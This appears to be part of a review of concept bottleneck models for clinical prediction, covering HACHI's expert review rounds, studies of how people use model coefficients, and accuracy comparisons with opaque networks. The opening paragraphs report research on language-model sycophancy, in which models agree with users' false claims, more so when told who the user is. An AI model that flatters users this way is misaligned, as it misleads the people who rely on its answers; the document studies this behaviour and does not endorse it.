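In HH-RLHF, the dataset behind the earlier regression, people mostly rewarded agreement when the user was right. The preference for inappropriate agreement was small in all three datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Chatbot Arena fits this conclusion less well, because its gap was much larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. The pattern seems to depend on who is choosing and what they are told to judge.

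These figures aren't adjusted for writing quality or any other feature, so they don't directly contradict the coefficient that Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported. The grader matched the majority human label on 275 of 299 test items, but other language models often labelled the preference data differently. It flagged 42.1% of responses for inappropriate agreement, while another grader flagged 30.6%. Random errors in the flags would shrink the gaps, so the true preference for flattery may be somewhat stronger than 2 points.

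A coefficient for a broad concept is an average over everything the definition includes. Suppose agreement has a coefficient of 0.30 when the user is right, which is the case in 80% of pairs, and zero when the user is wrong. In a model with a single agreement feature, the coefficient would be about 0.24, and a reader might wrongly conclude that people reward flattery. Two features, "agrees with a correct claim" and "agrees with a false claim", would show the difference. But someone would have to judge every claim, and the rarer feature's coefficient would be based on fewer cases.

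### What would support a causal reading

To estimate a causal effect, a modeller should start with one exposure and choose the other features to isolate its effect. For smoking and readmission, the modeller draws a causal diagram, lists what might affect both, and measures those factors as they were before the patient started smoking. If the aim is to estimate the total effect, the model should leave out consequences of smoking, such as lung disease. The modeller then has to defend the claim that no important confounder is missing. The modeller should not use a lasso to choose the features, because it can drop a confounder that is closely tied to smoking but adds little to the prediction. Westreich and Greenland suggest reporting only the main exposure's estimate in the table and moving the adjustment features to a footnote.

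An experiment can test for a cause with fewer assumptions than a regression needs. To find out whether people reward flattery, a researcher could write two versions of the same answer that differ only in whether they accept the user's false claim, and ask people to choose between them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues ran a similar comparison using 266 common misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. But the sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts and the correction didn't explain why the user was wrong, so the two differed in much more than agreement. When the correction did include an explanation, it usually scored higher, although the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions.

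Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, giving 14 language models the same 3,298 messages with and without a paragraph describing the user. The description raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases in individual models ranging from 0.3 to 21.4 points. A description of a different person had little effect. Since the messages were otherwise identical, the description must have caused the change, at least for the invented users in this test.

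Doctors can't ethically deny intensive care to patients with asthma to see what happens, but a full unit can create a natural experiment. Suppose 90% of these patients get intensive treatment when beds are free and 30% when they are not. With the invented death risks of 8% with intensive treatment and 20% without it, 9.2% of patients would die on days with free beds and 16.4% on full days. Dividing this 7.2-point difference by the difference in treatment rates, 0.6, gives 12 points, which is the effect of the treatment. Statisticians call the availability of beds an instrumental variable. The calculation is valid only if a full unit affects deaths in no other way, and overworked staff could easily break that condition.

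When none of this is possible, a sensitivity analysis can show how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result. If the concept really has no effect, a confounder that multiplies the risk by r produces an apparent risk ratio of

(1 + q1(r − 1)) / (1 + q0(r − 1))

where q1 is the share of people with the concept who also have the confounder, and q0 is the share among people without the concept. Suppose smokers are readmitted 1.5 times as often as nonsmokers, and someone suggests that poverty is the real reason. If poverty tripled the risk and affected 20% of nonsmokers, it would have to affect 55% of smokers to account for the whole difference. The hospital can check whether that is plausible from its own records or a local survey.

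## Reviewing the coefficients with domain experts

In the pneumonia study, someone who knew how hospitals work had to notice that the negative weight for asthma was odd, because no statistical test could have shown that hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Concept models allow this kind of review because every coefficient has a name that a doctor can judge. Feng and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, made such reviews part of the fitting process in their method, HACHI. They recorded the reviewers' objections at each stage, including for the five-concept head-injury model.

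### How HACHI works

HACHI has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, an AI agent built on a language model searches for a fixed number of yes/no questions, much as BC-LLM does, and fits a lasso logistic regression to the answers. Unlike BC-LLM, it accepts a new question only if the question raises the AUC on validation data, and it produces a single table of coefficients at the end.

In the outer loop, doctors and data scientists meet to discuss the result, using a web page that shows the coefficients, the language model's answers for each patient, the patients the model misclassified and its performance on a test set. The team can then rewrite the agent's prompts, remove patients from the data or change the code before the agent starts again. Each review took one to two hours. The agent also runs the search from several random seeds, so the reviewers can see which concepts change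 from run to run.

### Four rounds on head injuries

A CT scan can reveal a brain injury, but its radiation can cause cancer, so doctors try to scan only the children who need it. The most widely used rule for deciding this, PECARN, is designed to miss very few injuries, so it recommends scans for many uninjured children. A paediatric emergency doctor, a data analyst and three data scientists worked together to find a better model. Their data covered 400 children with a traumatic brain injury and 400 without, from emergency departments in Oakland and at Mission Bay in San Francisco. For children who had a scan, they tried to use only what doctors and nurses had written before it.

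| Round | Coefficient of each concept | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 loss of consciousness; 1.74 brain bleed; 1.58 neurological event; 1.23 note mentions a coma score; 1.10 seizure-free | 0.92 |
| 2 | 3.46 loss of consciousness; 1.50 normal coma score and aged at least 2; 1.04 convulsions; 0.82 altered mental status; −0.65 intact cranial nerves | 0.90 |
| 3 | 4.34 loss of consciousness; 1.41 history of mild brain injury; 1.21 swelling at the back of the head; 1.07 vision changes; −0.53 memory intact | 0.90 |
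| 4 | 1.58 unconsciousness; 0.73 altered mental status; 0.25 headache; 0.08 head trauma; −0.22 normal gait | 0.91 |

The first model had the highest AUC but also the most serious fault. Doctors usually learn of a brain bleed from a CT scan, so notes from before the scan should rarely mention one. The team found that many of the children had come from another hospital with a diagnosis already made, and the notes written on arrival recorded it. Checking the time of each note couldn't catch this, because the notes were written before the scan at the second hospital.

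This is outcome leakage, in which a feature contains information that exists only because someone already knows the outcome. The "brain bleed" concept would be useless to a doctor deciding whether to order a first scan, because nobody could answer the question yet. Other leaks would be harder to spot. If a model used "neurosurgeon consulted", for example, a reviewer would have to know that doctors often call a neurosurgeon after seeing the scan. Reviewers can't detect leakage from a high AUC either. When the team removed every child who already had scan results, leaving 304 cases, the AUC fell by only 0.02.

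The reviewers also objected to the concept "note mentions a coma score". The Glasgow Coma Scale measures how alert a patient is, but this question asked only whether the note included a score, so the agent had learned about note-writing rather than about the child. From round 2, every question had to begin "Does the note mention the patient having".

The new wording solved only part of the problem. In round 2, a normal coma score raised the predicted odds of brain injury by a factor of 4.5, when it should have lowered them. Feng and colleagues don't explain why, but the feature probably still reflected what staff chose to write down. Suppose staff record a coma score for 80% of injured children and 40% of the others, because they are more worried about the injured ones, and that 80% of the recorded scores are normal among injured children and 95% among the rest. The notes then mention a normal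 score for 64% of injured children but only 38% of the others, which gives a coefficient of +1.06. If the model also had the feature "score recorded", the coefficient for a normal score would be −1.56, negative as a doctor would expect.

In round 3, the team instead let the agent add a concept only if its coefficient had the sign the language model predicted from medical knowledge. All five signs now looked reasonable and the AUC stayed at 0.90. But when the reviewers split the results by hospital, they found an AUC of 0.93 in Oakland and 0.71 at Mission Bay. Three quarters of the children came from Oakland, a trauma centre that receives more severe cases, and loss of consciousness separated injured from uninjured children well there but not at Mission Bay.

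For round 4, the team gave the two hospitals equal weight in the fit, so each Mission Bay child counted about three times as much as an Oakland child. The AUC rose to 0.80 at Mission Bay and stayed at 0.93 in Oakland. Such weighting costs some precision. The effective size of a weighted sample is roughly

(Σwi)² / Σwi²

where wi is the weight of case i. With a 3:1 ratio, this is 75% of the actual number of children. The team also chose the remedy after seeing the gap, so new patients from Mission Bay would be a fairer test of the 0.80.

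### Reading the final five coefficients

| Concept | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Share of children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconsciousness | 1.58 | 4.9 | 39% |
| Altered mental status | 0.73 | 2.1 | 13% |
| Headache | 0.25 | 1.3 | 42% |
| Head trauma | 0.08 | 1.1 | 95% |
| Normal gait | −0.22 | 0.8 | 56% |

A child who lost consciousness and has an altered mental status has about ten times the predicted odds of a child with neither, if the other answers are the same. Most of the model's ability to rank children comes from loss of consciousness, which has the largest coefficient and a fairly even split between yes and no. The lasso has shrunk all five coefficients, so the unpenalised odds ratios would probably be further from 1. The team sampled equal numbers of injured and uninjured children, so the intercept needs correcting before anyone reads a probability from the model.

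"Head trauma" surprised the reviewers, since the dataset was supposed to contain only children with head injuries. They read the language model's answers and found that the other 5% were children with a suspected injury that nobody had witnessed, such as an abandoned child. The model gives these children slightly lower odds because their history is unknown, and no doctor would want it to do that. The coefficient is only 0.08, and with so few children in this group, it is hard to distinguish from zero. Removing the concept would make the model simpler with almost no loss of accuracy.

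"Normal gait" still has the problem that the coma score had. A "no" can mean that the child walked unsteadily or that nobody recorded the child's gait. Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians could answer the five questions themselves during a visit, without a language model. Clinicians would then answer "yes" for many children whose notes would not have mentioned gait, so the coefficient may no longer be right.

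Feng and colleagues compared the model with PECARN, using a language model to extract PECARN's criteria from the same notes. PECARN had an AUC of 0.75. A longer list of risk factors from earlier research and a medical AI tool had an AUC of 0.88 without any rounds of review. With the threshold set to catch about 91% of injuries, the final model correctly cleared 81% of uninjured children, compared with 48% for the first model. The 95% interval for the 81% is wide, from 55% to 88%. A threshold that misses one injured child in eleven is also a poor basis for comparison with PECARN, which is meant to miss fewer injuries even if that leads to more unnecessary scans.

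### The kidney-injury model

A second team, whose doctor was an anaesthetist, used HACHI to predict acute kidney injury in the week after general surgery. The data were anaesthetists' preoperative notes for 800 patients who developed the condition and 800 who did not. The agent fitted a model with ten concepts, without access to data from patients in the later period.

| Round | Main change | AUC, 2016 to March 2024 | AUC, April to December 2024 |
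|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patient characteristics only | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Type of surgery included | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 3 | Precise definitions, medications suggested | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The largest gain came when the reviewers pointed out that the default prompts asked only about patients, and that the operation often matters more. In the final model, the coefficient is 0.91 for major surgery and −0.74 for minimally invasive surgery. Chronic kidney disease has the largest, at 1.05.

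In round 3, the team replaced vague questions with ones that gave examples, such as a heart rate above 100 for tachycardia. Feng and colleagues credit this precision for the rise in AUC from 0.70 to 0.73, but the AUC in the later period fell slightly. Clear definitions are still useful because they make two doctors more likely to give the same answer. The anaesthetist also suspected that patients' regular medications would help, but none were among the final ten. For comparison, an established score for the same condition had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.66 in the first period and about 0.67 in the second.

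Both models come from past records at a single academic medical centre, where the reviewers also worked. Each team had only one or two clinicians, so a different doctor might have objected to different concepts. The web page also showed test results after every round, so the teams could adjust their models to the test set without intending to. The kidney model's test on a later period is a better check. Feng and colleagues say that both models need testing on new patients in routine care before hospitals use them.

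### Should a model have to get the signs right?

The sign rule in round 3 can prevent mistakes. Suppose a concept's true coefficient is 0.3 and its standard error is 0.5, which is plausible for an uncommon clinical finding in a few hundred patients. The estimate will be negative about 27% of the time. If doctors have good reason to believe that the finding is dangerous, rejecting a negative estimate uses knowledge that the sample is too small to provide. The medical image classifier KnoBo takes a softer approach, penalising unexpected signs without banning them.

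However, once the rule is in place, agreement with medical expectations is no longer evidence for the model. If each sign were equally likely to be positive or negative, five unconstrained coefficients would all match the doctors' expectations in only about one model in 32, but with the rule they always match. The sensible signs in the round 3 model therefore give a doctor no reason to trust it more, because the software guaranteed them.

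A sign rule also misses leakage, because leaked features usually have the expected sign. "Brain bleed" would have passed. The rule can hide true findings too. It would have excluded asthma from the pneumonia model or given it no weight, and nobody would have had a reason to ask how hospitals treated patients with asthma. Correlated concepts can also have unexpected signs for good reasons.

The source of the expectations that the software enforces also matters. HACHI takes them from a language model, while *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) takes them from one radiologist, who specified how 11 concepts relate to six findings. The next step is for radiologists to rate explanations from this model and from an unconstrained version, so it is not yet known whether the constraint makes explanations more useful.

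Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, suggest giving experts several sets of predictive concepts and letting them choose. On health records, their method found four of five predefined concepts that it had not been given. This lets experts see the alternatives, but an expert who picks the most familiar set may still reject one that is surprising but correct.

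A better procedure is to ask the doctors to write down the sign they expect for each coefficient before they see the model, then fit the model without sign constraints and investigate every mismatch. If the team later adds a sign constraint, it can report both versions and the difference in performance.

### Do people notice errors when they see the weights?

HACHI's reviewers found several faults, but nobody knows how many they missed, because measuring that requires knowing in advance where the errors are. In round 1, "seizure-free" tripled the predicted odds of a brain injury, but it was not one of the two major problems the reviewers raised. The first kidney model gave a coefficient of −1.01 to low hematocrit, a sign of anaemia, although doctors usually regard anaemia as a risk factor. The summary of that review doesn't mention this coefficient.

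*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half saw the coefficients, and half saw only the inputs and the predicted price. Every model gave the same prediction for the apartments used to compare these groups, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

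The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. After ten practice apartments, each person priced ten ordinary apartments and two strange ones. One strange apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms.

People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions on ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see coefficients corrected the model less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same results. In both experiments, people who saw the eight-feature model with its coefficients made the least accurate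 estimates on ordinary apartments.

The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing any model, and visible coefficients no longer made a difference. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model when they saw no warning, but the researchers found no significant difference among people who saw one.

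These results are a reason not to show busy doctors a table of coefficients by default. They are weaker evidence against HACHI's reviews, where specialists spend an hour or more looking for faults in the model as a whole. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the strange apartments in a similar way, after seeing from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say this would have been harder with an opaque model. They also point out that the eight-feature model had a negative weight for the total number of rooms. This was a legitimate correction for the bedrooms and bathrooms already counted, but participants may have thought it was a mistake.

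*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features shown affected how well people could pick the more accurate of two models.

### Concept models in users' hands

More recent experiments test whether people catch wrong concept values. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, gave 705 members of the public a logistic regression on six hard concepts. The tasks were either to spot fraudulent emails or to tell two species of sparrow apart. The model was right on eight of every ten items. The table shows how often participants were right.

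| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the concepts did not significantly improve their overall accuracy over showing only the answer. It helped with emails that the model got wrong, where people's accuracy was 68% with concepts and 55% without. For the sparrows, people who edited at least one concept did better than those who saw only the answer, but they may also have been more motivated.

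About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Participants changed 33% of the wrong values for sparrows and 22% for emails, so most errors remained even when fixing them took one click. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts must be easy to identify and users must work with them actively.

Experiments with clinicians are much smaller. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 dermatology clinicians to diagnose ten skin images each, using a concept model that was right on seven of them. Its second stage was a small neural network, so it had no simple coefficients. Seven clinicians edited concepts, but only 14 of their 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis. Clinicians who made edits were right 78.6% of the time, and the others 78.0%.

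The clinicians agreed with the model's first answer on 82% of the images where they edited no concepts and 66% of those where they edited some. Furby and colleagues interpret the higher figure as a sign that the clinicians trusted the model too much, since it was only 70% accurate. But clinicians probably edited concepts when they already disagreed with the model, which would produce the same gap even if editing had no effect on trust.

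In *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists read 300 cases alone, then again more than two weeks later with a network that uses standard descriptions of a lesion's shape and margin. The share of cancers they caught rose from 67.9% to 74.0%, with almost no change in false alarms. The study had no group that saw the network's prediction without the supporting evidence, so the prediction alone may explain the gain. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, where ten clinicians estimated fetal age from ultrasound images, most of the improvement came from the predictions. Seeing a model's predictions reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, a difference that could easily be chance.

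Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Only six of the studies covered concept-based explanations. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies directly tested safety, for example by including cases that the model got wrong, and two of those found a benefit. A hospital therefore can't assume that doctors will catch a concept model's errors in use, and should look for them before deploying the model.

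### A checklist for the review

The order matters, because a leak found in the first step makes the later results meaningless.

1. Check when each feature becomes known. For every concept, a clinician should say who records it, when, and what that person already knows about the outcome. Read some notes from transferred and returning patients, whose diagnosis may predate the visit. PROBAST+AI, a tool for assessing prediction models, also asks whether each predictor is available at the time of prediction, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Postoperative Nausea and Vomiting Among Surgical Patients*.

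2. Check the wording. Two clinicians should answer each question for the same 50 or so notes without seeing the outcome or each other's answers. Rewrite any question on which they often disagree. Decide what a missing mention means, and add a separate "recorded" feature if staff record the finding mainly when they are worried.

3. Compare the signs with expectations that the clinicians wrote down beforehand. Look for a cause of each mismatch, such as treatment, overlap with another concept or recording habits, before removing or constraining anything.

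4. Check the sizes. Convert coefficients to odds ratios and ask whether any sign could be that informative. Loss of consciousness had an odds ratio of 77 in round 3 of the head-injury model, which was a reason to look at where those patients came from. Very small coefficients deserve a look too, since the concept may not be worth the effort of collecting it.

5. Compare sites. Calculate the AUC and calibration separately for each hospital, and refit the same concepts at each one if there are enough cases. If a coefficient differs greatly between hospitals, a single model may need an interaction, or each hospital may need its own.

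6. Read the misclassified cases, starting with the most confident mistakes. Sort them into wrong concept values, missing concepts and patients whose outcome nobody could have predicted from the notes. Then read a random sample of correct predictions, because, as *ReCAP* (2026) warns, a correct diagnosis can rest on wrong concepts. If 5% of correct predictions contain such an error, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

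## How much accuracy is lost or gained

A concept model can pass an expert review and still predict worse than an opaque network trained on the same cases. Many researchers expect this, but Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth. A well-known drawing from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain, but she points out that it has no data behind it and no units on its axes.

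She limits her claim to structured data with meaningful features, where she writes that neural networks and other complex classifiers often perform no better than logistic regression after preprocessing. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could understand its models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly.

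Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict rearrest. It needs more than 130 inputs, but she reports that three rules using only age and past crimes are equally accurate. Longer forms are also more likely to contain errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one error.

Rudin uses "structured data" to mean tables whose columns already have a meaning, such as age or number of arrests, so the concept extractor's work is done before the comparison begins. A photograph is made of pixels, and the brightness of one pixel is no evidence about a mole. Words in a clinical note carry more meaning, but the word "seizures" also appears in "no history of seizures". A modeller who wants meaningful features from photographs or notes has to construct them first, and can lose information in the process. Rudin accepts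 that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and claims only that some forms of interpretability can be built into vision networks without losing accuracy.

The two positions therefore mostly concern different kinds of data. The belief in a trade-off came partly from image recognition, where neural networks overtook the early attribute classifiers, while most of Rudin's evidence comes from tabular data. In a concept model, the regression works on a table, but an extractor must first fill in that table from an image or text.

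### Evidence from clinical tables

Reviews of medical prediction models partly support Rudin on tabular data, though many of their comparisons are weak. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers models that predict which stroke patients will not recover even after doctors reopen the blocked artery. Regression models had a mean AUC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87). Machine-learning models had a mean of 0.81 and a wider range (0.65 to 0.98), probably because many of them used small samples.

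In contrast, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* reports a higher pooled AUC for machine learning (0.846) than for regression (0.775). It covers leaks where surgeons have rejoined the gut after removing a stomach cancer. The comparison includes only two machine-learning models and four regression models, and the difference could be chance (p = 0.09).

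Both reviews compare averages from different studies. If the regression studies happened to include patients whose outcomes were easier to predict, regression would look better than it is. *Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes* is better designed because it compares the two methods within each study. It uses the best-performing machine-learning model from each study, which slightly favours machine learning because the best of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck. *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches*, on coronary artery disease, adds a second safeguard by repeating its analysis without the studies at high risk of bias.

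In *Predicting Postpartum Hemorrhage Using Clinical Features Extracted With Large Language Models*, Woo, Zighelboim and colleagues (2025) tried to predict heavy bleeding after birth from records made before labour. On laboratory results, diagnoses and other structured data from 4,593 deliveries, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.66 when they defined the outcome by treatment and 0.69 when they defined it by blood loss. XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees and can represent interactions, did about as well on the same data, with AUCs of 0.65 and 0.71.

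### What a fair comparison needs

The modeller should give both models the same cases and inputs and put as much effort into tuning the network as into tuning the concept model, which did not happen in BC-LLM's bird test.

Researchers also need an interval for the difference in accuracy, because separate intervals for the two models can overlap even when one is reliably better. Suppose a network classifies 2 percentage points more of 1,000 test images correctly than a concept model does. How certain that lead is depends on the images that only one of the models gets right:

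| Only the network is right | Only the concept model is right | Network's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 images | 20 images | 2 points | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| 160 images | 140 images | 2 points | −1.4 to 5.4 |

A small lead in accuracy is convincing in the first row, where the models mostly fail on the same images, but the lead in the second row could be luck because the models fail on different images.

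The comparison should include calibration as well as AUC, and at least one test should use a site that supplied no training data.

Concept models should also be compared at equal sparsity. A model that uses 30 concepts for each decision can reach high accuracy more easily than one that uses five, but its explanations are harder to read. If a paper reports accuracy only for the 30-concept model, readers can't tell how much accuracy is lost with the shorter explanations.

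### Splitting the gap into its causes

A concept model can be less accurate than a network for three reasons. Its concept list may omit something that matters, the extractor may assign wrong values, or the outcome may depend on the concepts in a way that a logistic regression can't express. If people have labelled the concepts in a sample of cases, a modeller can fit four models to estimate how much each problem contributes to the gap.

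| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| N: opaque network on the raw images | 90% |
| F: flexible classifier on human concept labels | 86% |
| H: logistic regression on human concept labels | 84% |
| E: logistic regression on extracted concept values | 78% |

The total gap of 12 points is then

N − E = (N − F) + (F − H) + (H − E)

The network is 4 points more accurate than a flexible classifier given human concept labels, which suggests that the concept set is incomplete. Replacing the logistic regression with the flexible classifier gains 2 points by capturing interactions and curves that a linear model leaves out. Replacing the extracted concept values with human labels gains 6 points, so this modeller should improve the extractor first.

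The split is only approximate. If the extracted scores leak information about the outcome, E rises and the extractor looks better than it is. N − F can also be negative, for example if the annotators knew the diagnosis or the network had too few images to learn from.

Without human labels, the modeller can add a residual term to the regression:

log-odds = b0 + b1c1 + ... + bkck + r(x)

Here r(x) is the output of an opaque model that receives the raw input x. The modeller fits the concept coefficients first, holds them fixed, and then fits r(x) to the remaining error. The rise in accuracy shows how much the named concepts missed but not why, because r(x) can make up for badly extracted concepts and missing interactions as well as missing concepts.

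A residual can also account for much of the decision. Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) tested PCBM-h, a hybrid of this kind, on chest X-rays in *DDxBasis*. The residual supplied 35–79% of the margin by which the model preferred its answer to the alternative. Koh and colleagues warn that a direct path from image to outcome also makes corrections unreliable. If a doctor changes "bone spur" to 0, the residual may still contain information about the bone spur.

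*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) also isolates the effect of the concept list by changing only the list. It starts with yes/no questions that a language model writes in one attempt, then improves them over several rounds. For both the original and the improved questions, a language model answers them and a logistic regression classifies the texts, so any difference in accuracy comes from the questions.

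### Photographs and scans

Koh and colleagues (2020) showed that the loss in accuracy depends heavily on the task. For knee X-rays, the table gives the typical error (root mean square error) on an arthritis scale from 0 to 3. For birds, it gives the share of photographs that each model misclassified when choosing among 200 species.

| Model | Knee X-rays | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
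| Concept model, joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Concept model, sequential training | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Concept model, independent training | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The concept models lost no accuracy on the X-rays. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the images did about as well as the standard network trained on all of them. But radiologists assign the arthritis grade by looking at the same signs that served as concepts, so the concepts were unusually well suited to the task. On the birds, joint training narrowed the gap to 2.4 points, but it also carries the greatest risk of leakage, and the researchers gave the concept labels very little weight. The 6.5-point gap for independent training is a safer estimate of the accuracy lost by using the concepts as named.

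Some of the remaining error on the X-rays came from the extractor. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten predicted concepts with the radiologists' values, the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Without corrections, a linear second stage did about as well as a small neural network. Corrections helped less with the linear layer, though, and the researchers could not explain why.

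They also worked out why a bottleneck can beat a direct model. They compared a linear regression from d inputs straight to the outcome with one that passes through k concepts. Excess error is the error above the lowest possible. As the training set grows,

(excess error with concepts) / (excess error without) ≤ ((k/d)vY + vC) / (vY + vC)

where vY is the variance of the noise in the outcome and vC the variance of the noise in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and concepts a tenth as noisy as the outcome, the ratio is at most (0.01 + 0.1) / 1.1 = 0.1. The concept labels give the model ten cleaner targets to learn from. The derivation assumes that the inputs affect the outcome only through the listed concepts, which is roughly true of arthritis grades but seldom of other problems.

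More recent work compares models at equal sparsity, using one of two measures. The first, the number of effective concepts (NEC), is the average number of nonzero weights per class in the final layer. A low NEC severely restricts models with few classes. For example, a melanoma classifier with a single output and an NEC of 5 can use only five concepts for all patients.

The other measure, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), counts the fewest concepts that together make up a set share of the total contribution to a decision, usually 95%. A concept's contribution is its score multiplied by its weight, ignoring the sign. If the contributions are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is 4.0 and the four largest add up to 3.8, so the count is 4. Unlike NEC, NCC allows for classes whose appearance varies between pictures, such as pineapples, which may be peeled or growing in a field.

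*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* uses this measure to test M-CBM, which takes its concepts from the opaque network it is meant to replace. A sparse autoencoder finds features in the network. GPT-4.1 then names each feature and labels about 1,000 images for it. The researchers train an extractor on those labels and a sparse linear classifier on the extractor's scores. The table shows accuracy with an average of five contributing concepts.

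| Dataset | Opaque network | M-CBM | Label-free concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 76.7% | 73.7% | 58.1% |
| ISIC 2018 (skin lesions) | 79.4% | 72.8% | 61.4% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

In Oikarinen and colleagues' own test, where each class could have about 30 nonzero weights, the label-free model reached 74.3% accuracy on the birds. With five contributing concepts, it loses another 16 points. M-CBM loses only 3 points compared with the network, probably because the network has already learned to detect the concepts.

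M-CBM's accuracy on the birds was 74.2%, averaged over limits from 5 to 30 contributing concepts. With about ten or more concepts, it did about as well with random words, as could be expected from the earlier tests with random strings. Real concepts had a clear advantage only with three to five. The accuracy of the short explanation is therefore better evidence than this higher average that the predictions depend on the named concepts.

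The skin-lesion result also shows that the measured loss depends on which network M-CBM is compared with. The opaque network had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 75.4%, and M-CBM had 70.1%, a loss of about 5 points. But Huang and colleagues put the best published results on the same benchmark at 85.3–87.5%, which is at least 15 points above M-CBM.

### Accurate predictions from wrong concepts

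High accuracy with few concepts is still not enough if the concepts are wrong. *Clarity* proposes a score that combines three quantities. Sparsity is the share of concepts that are inactive in an image, precision is the share of active concepts that people also marked as present, and accuracy refers to the final classification. The score is their harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

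A harmonic mean is low whenever one of its parts is low, so a model can't make up for wrong concepts with accurate classifications. Two models for the 200 bird species illustrate this:

| Source of concept values | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarities | 83.2% | 0.837 | 0.153 | 0.33 |
| Extractor trained on human labels | 77.5% | 0.966 | 0.538 | 0.72 |

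The classifier built on CLIP's concept scores was nearly 6 points more accurate than the other model, even though those scores were close to chance for these bird attributes, with an AUC of about 0.57. It activated about 51 of the 312 concepts for each bird, and only about 8 of those were correct. The other model activated about 11, of which about 6 were correct. Someone who chose between the two on accuracy and sparsity alone could easily pick the model whose explanations are mostly false.

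In one study, 50 people saw only the active concepts for each image and judged whether the model had classified it correctly. Their average confidence in a model correlated strongly with its Clarity (0.97) and its precision (0.94), but tended to be lower for more accurate models. The study included few models, so the difference between 0.97 and 0.94 means little, but people did seem to notice wrong concepts.

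### Medical images in late 2026

Huang and colleagues' DDxBasis comes close to the best opaque models, but its concepts do not start out with human names. It learns 144 visual patterns, without any concept labels, from the layers of a general-purpose vision network whose weights stay unchanged. Each pattern adds a fixed amount of evidence for each diagnosis when it is fully present. The system then groups the patterns into four to six axes, each contrasting two groups of diagnoses. The axes add up to exactly the same total as the patterns, so grouping them loses no accuracy.

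The table compares it with models whose concepts are named from the start. The figures are balanced accuracy for skin lesions and bone-marrow cells, and AUC times 100 for chest X-rays.

| Model | Skin lesions | Bone-marrow cells | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free concept model | 65.5 | 50.6 | 79.7 |
| Explicd (written diagnostic criteria) | 76.1 | 74.3 | 75.6 |
| PCBM-h (named concepts plus residual) | 77.9 | 67.3 | 80.2 |
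| DDxBasis | 86.1 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| Best published models | 85.3–87.5 | 71.4–75.7 | 82.3–84.4 |

On skin lesions, DDxBasis leads the models with named concepts by at least 8 points. Part of this lead may come from the extractor, since those models used a different network, MedSigLIP, to match images with text. On the bone-marrow cells, MedSigLIP recognised only 4 of 30 terms for cell shape, which would severely limit any model that depended on those terms.

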